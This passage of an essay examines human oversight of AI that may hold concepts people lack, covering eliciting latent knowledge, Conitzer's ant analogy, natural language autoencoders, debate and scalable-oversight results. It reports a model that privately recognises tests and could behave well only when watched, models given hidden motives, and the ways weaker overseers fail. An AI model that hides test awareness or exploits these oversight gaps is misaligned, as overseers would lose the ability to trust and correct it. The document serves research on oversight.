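The choice between them becomes harder when the machine and its overseers use different concepts. For instance, the machine might track the positions of atoms and have nothing in its model that corresponds to "the diamond". A reporter that translates would then need rules for finding diamonds among atoms, which may make it more complicated than one that imitates a person. Training that favours simple programs, as the computer model of counting did, could produce the imitator.

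Pirahã quantity words are a small example of such a mismatch, though not one from the report. Suppose a machine that tracks exact numbers has to tell a Pirahã speaker how many spools are in a closed box, using only *hói* and *hoí*. In Frank and colleagues' experiment, speakers used *hoí* for six spools when the number was rising, and some used *hói* for six when it was falling. Either word could therefore be an honest answer, depending on what the listener compares the box with. She couldn't learn from either word that someone had removed one of seven spools. The machine could tell her much more by laying out a balloon for each spool.

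The Alignment Research Center mostly sets aside questions with no clear answer in human terms and concentrates on ones like whether the diamond is still in the vault. A reporter that answered these honestly would be extremely useful. It would give people facts that only the machine had, but no new concepts, so they could still ask only about things they had already thought of.

### Ants that oversee people

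The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer thinks the most important options may be ones people would never think to ask about. No human author can give an example of an option no human could imagine, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made people serve them. The people do what the ants want according to the ants' own concepts, and Conitzer tells the story through seven short memoirs by these people.

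| What people do for the ants | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Only tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Nobody studies disease, and colonies collapse |
| Whatever gives people the most satisfaction from killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| The same tasks as before, though they may study in their free time | They identify a deadly fungus but do not fight it |
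| Only give the ants information | They can point out food and predators but cannot explain infection |
| Use what they know, but only in actions the ants recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves anthills and their surroundings unchanged | They fill the galaxy with people who guard one species on one planet |
| Whatever a council thinks the ants would want if they understood | The council disagrees about how to interpret them |

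The ants could not understand an anteater farm even if someone tried to explain it, unlike the people in the usual stories about badly chosen goals, who can see afterwards what they should have foreseen. A rule that allows only recognisable actions might prevent the farms, but it would also forbid the antifungal. Conitzer doubts that the rule would even be safe, since people might steer ants towards anteaters in order to rescue them at the last moment.

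The council faces the same difficulty as a procedure that idealizes a person's values by extending her deliberation. Ants that could think about space travel would have to be very different from actual ants, so Conitzer suspects that the question of what they would want may have no answer. If the council simply maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for them.

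The ant analogy assumes a fixed limit on understanding, because no lesson could teach an ant about infection. Conitzer considers the reply that AI may not get much further than people, in which case people could still contribute to decisions with enough effort and help. He finds it implausible that human intelligence is already near a maximum, given how recently humans appeared. He takes more seriously the idea that language and culture let people keep extending what they understand, but sees no reason to be confident that they can come to understand everything important. He points out that after a century, physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics.

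Physicists can check a machine's predictions without such an intuition, so this is weak evidence of a limit that would prevent oversight. The research on number also suggests a possibility between the ants and Conitzer's more modest kinds of AI. A man without numerals may be unable to follow a trader's accounts, but he can use a tally stick at once and may learn to count later. The memoirs therefore describe well what oversight would be like under a fixed limit, but they don't help anyone judge whether people would face one.

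Conitzer suspects that many researchers who discuss superintelligent AI are really thinking of a less capable system, and that methods people can test today are less likely to work on a system as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. He still considers these methods important, because less capable systems could also threaten human survival.

### Turning a model's activity into text

Instead of asking a system what it knows, researchers can try to read its internal activity. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces more words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way of turning an activation into English with copies of the model itself:

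1. Researchers take an activation, *h*, from the model they want to study.
2. A second copy of the model receives *h* and writes a description of it.
3. A third copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Its attempt is *ĥ*.

Training rewards the second and third copies for making the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small. The reasoning is that if another copy can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must contain most of the information in the activation.

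The descriptions can reveal plans that the model, Claude, has not yet put into words. In an example from *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Claude had to continue a rhyme about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". Before Claude began the second line, the description included a plan to end it with "rabbit", with "habit" as an alternative.

The same method suggests that Claude often recognises tests without saying so. In a test of whether it would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, the descriptions contained signs of this awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to the use of their data. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a system's record, because a system that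 can tell when it is being tested could behave well only during tests.

Anthropic also tested whether the descriptions help investigators. Researchers trained a small model to have a hidden motive that led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An investigator with the descriptions identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for an investigator with other tools. Neither had access to the data that had instilled the motive. At a success rate of 13%, twenty independent attempts would find the motive at least once about 94% of the time. But someone would still have to pick the right answer out of the wrong ones, which the researchers could do because they had planted the motive.

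The descriptions are sometimes wrong. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text Claude had read. People can catch this kind of error by looking at the text, but an invented account of Claude's reasoning is harder to check. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret.

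It is also unclear what would happen to a concept with no English name. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the rebuilt activations capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. An unfamiliar concept might be in the part that is lost, or the description might replace it with the nearest familiar idea. Another copy of Claude also reads the description and determines its score. Hewitt and colleagues found that the word "lack" could make two different models give short answers, though no person would guess that meaning. A description that is clear to Claude could likewise mislead a person.

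The method therefore gives people an account in concepts they already have. That may be enough for them to discover that a model suspects a test or plans to hide something, since people understand tests and concealment well. Researchers who wanted to teach people one of the model's own concepts would have to test whether someone who had read many descriptions could predict what the model would do in a new case.

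Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a different tool, which shows concepts from a model's intermediate layers as words or parts of words. Their version shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but it can only show concepts for which the model has a suitable word.

Researchers need such tools more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team has largely turned from explaining whole networks to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Its monitors of models' internal activity catch some problems that other methods miss,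 but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change in 2025, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, is more optimistic about full explanations, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. One neuron in an older image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer made sense to people. Ordinary improvements to the model's design made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If this holds for the most capable models, their basic concepts may be less foreign than many researchers feared. An overseer would still have to understand how millions of such neurons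 work together, which understanding each neuron separately does not guarantee.

### Weaker judges of stronger systems

An overseer could also have two capable systems argue, then decide between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AI models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between them. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Weaker AI models acting as judges scored 76% with a debate and 48% without.

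The debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed which quotations appeared in it, so judges had some verified quotations to rely on. The judges also had all the concepts they needed, because anyone who read the story could have understood it. The experiment is good evidence that debate can make up for missing information, but it did not test whether it can do the same for a missing concept.

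Later results give less reason for confidence when the gap in ability is large. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a weaker model would succeed in overseeing a stronger one in four games. With a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger side normally wins about ten contests in eleven, oversight would succeed 52% of the time in debate, but only 14% in Mafia (a game about detecting liars), 10% in finding hidden flaws in code, and 9% in a war game. The differences suggest that the form of the check matters a great deal, though four games are too few to show which features of debate make oversight easier.

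Adding more judges does not necessarily help. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also from 2025, Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. Ten men who compare notes on a trader gain accuracy because they misjudge in different directions, so ten judges with the same blind spot would gain almost nothing by doing the same.

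A debater could in principle teach the judge a new concept during a debate. Researchers could test this by then giving the judge a new question without debaters, much as the grandmasters faced new positions after studying AlphaZero's moves. If the judge did no better than before, the debate had helped her reach a verdict without improving her understanding.

### Where the comparison with number fails

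In all the experiments on number, someone present could count and so could tell whether an answer was right. Frank and colleagues knew that seven spools should be matched with seven balloons, and the Everetts knew what they were trying to teach. If only a machine has a concept, nobody can check an overseer's answers. She may approve a plan for sensible reasons without noticing that they leave out the one consideration that matters.

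The villagers who asked for lessons in 1980 suspected that the traders were cheating them and knew that counting would help them find out. An overseer may not suspect that she is missing anything, though surprises can give her a clue. If a chess program keeps winning after moves that strong players consider pointless, the players have reason to look for an idea they lack. They are surprised because they can see who won the game. When the result is hard to judge, a missing concept may cause no surprise.

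Numbers also stay the same while people learn them, so the Shipibo-Konibo could take as long as they needed to adopt the Quechua numerals. But an AI company may replace its model within months, and the new model may have learned concepts the old one lacked. Suppose each new model arrives after six months with ten new concepts that matter for oversight, and a specialist needs two months to learn one. She can learn three before the next model arrives. Four specialists could divide up the ten, but none of them could judge alone a plan that depended on how all ten worked together.
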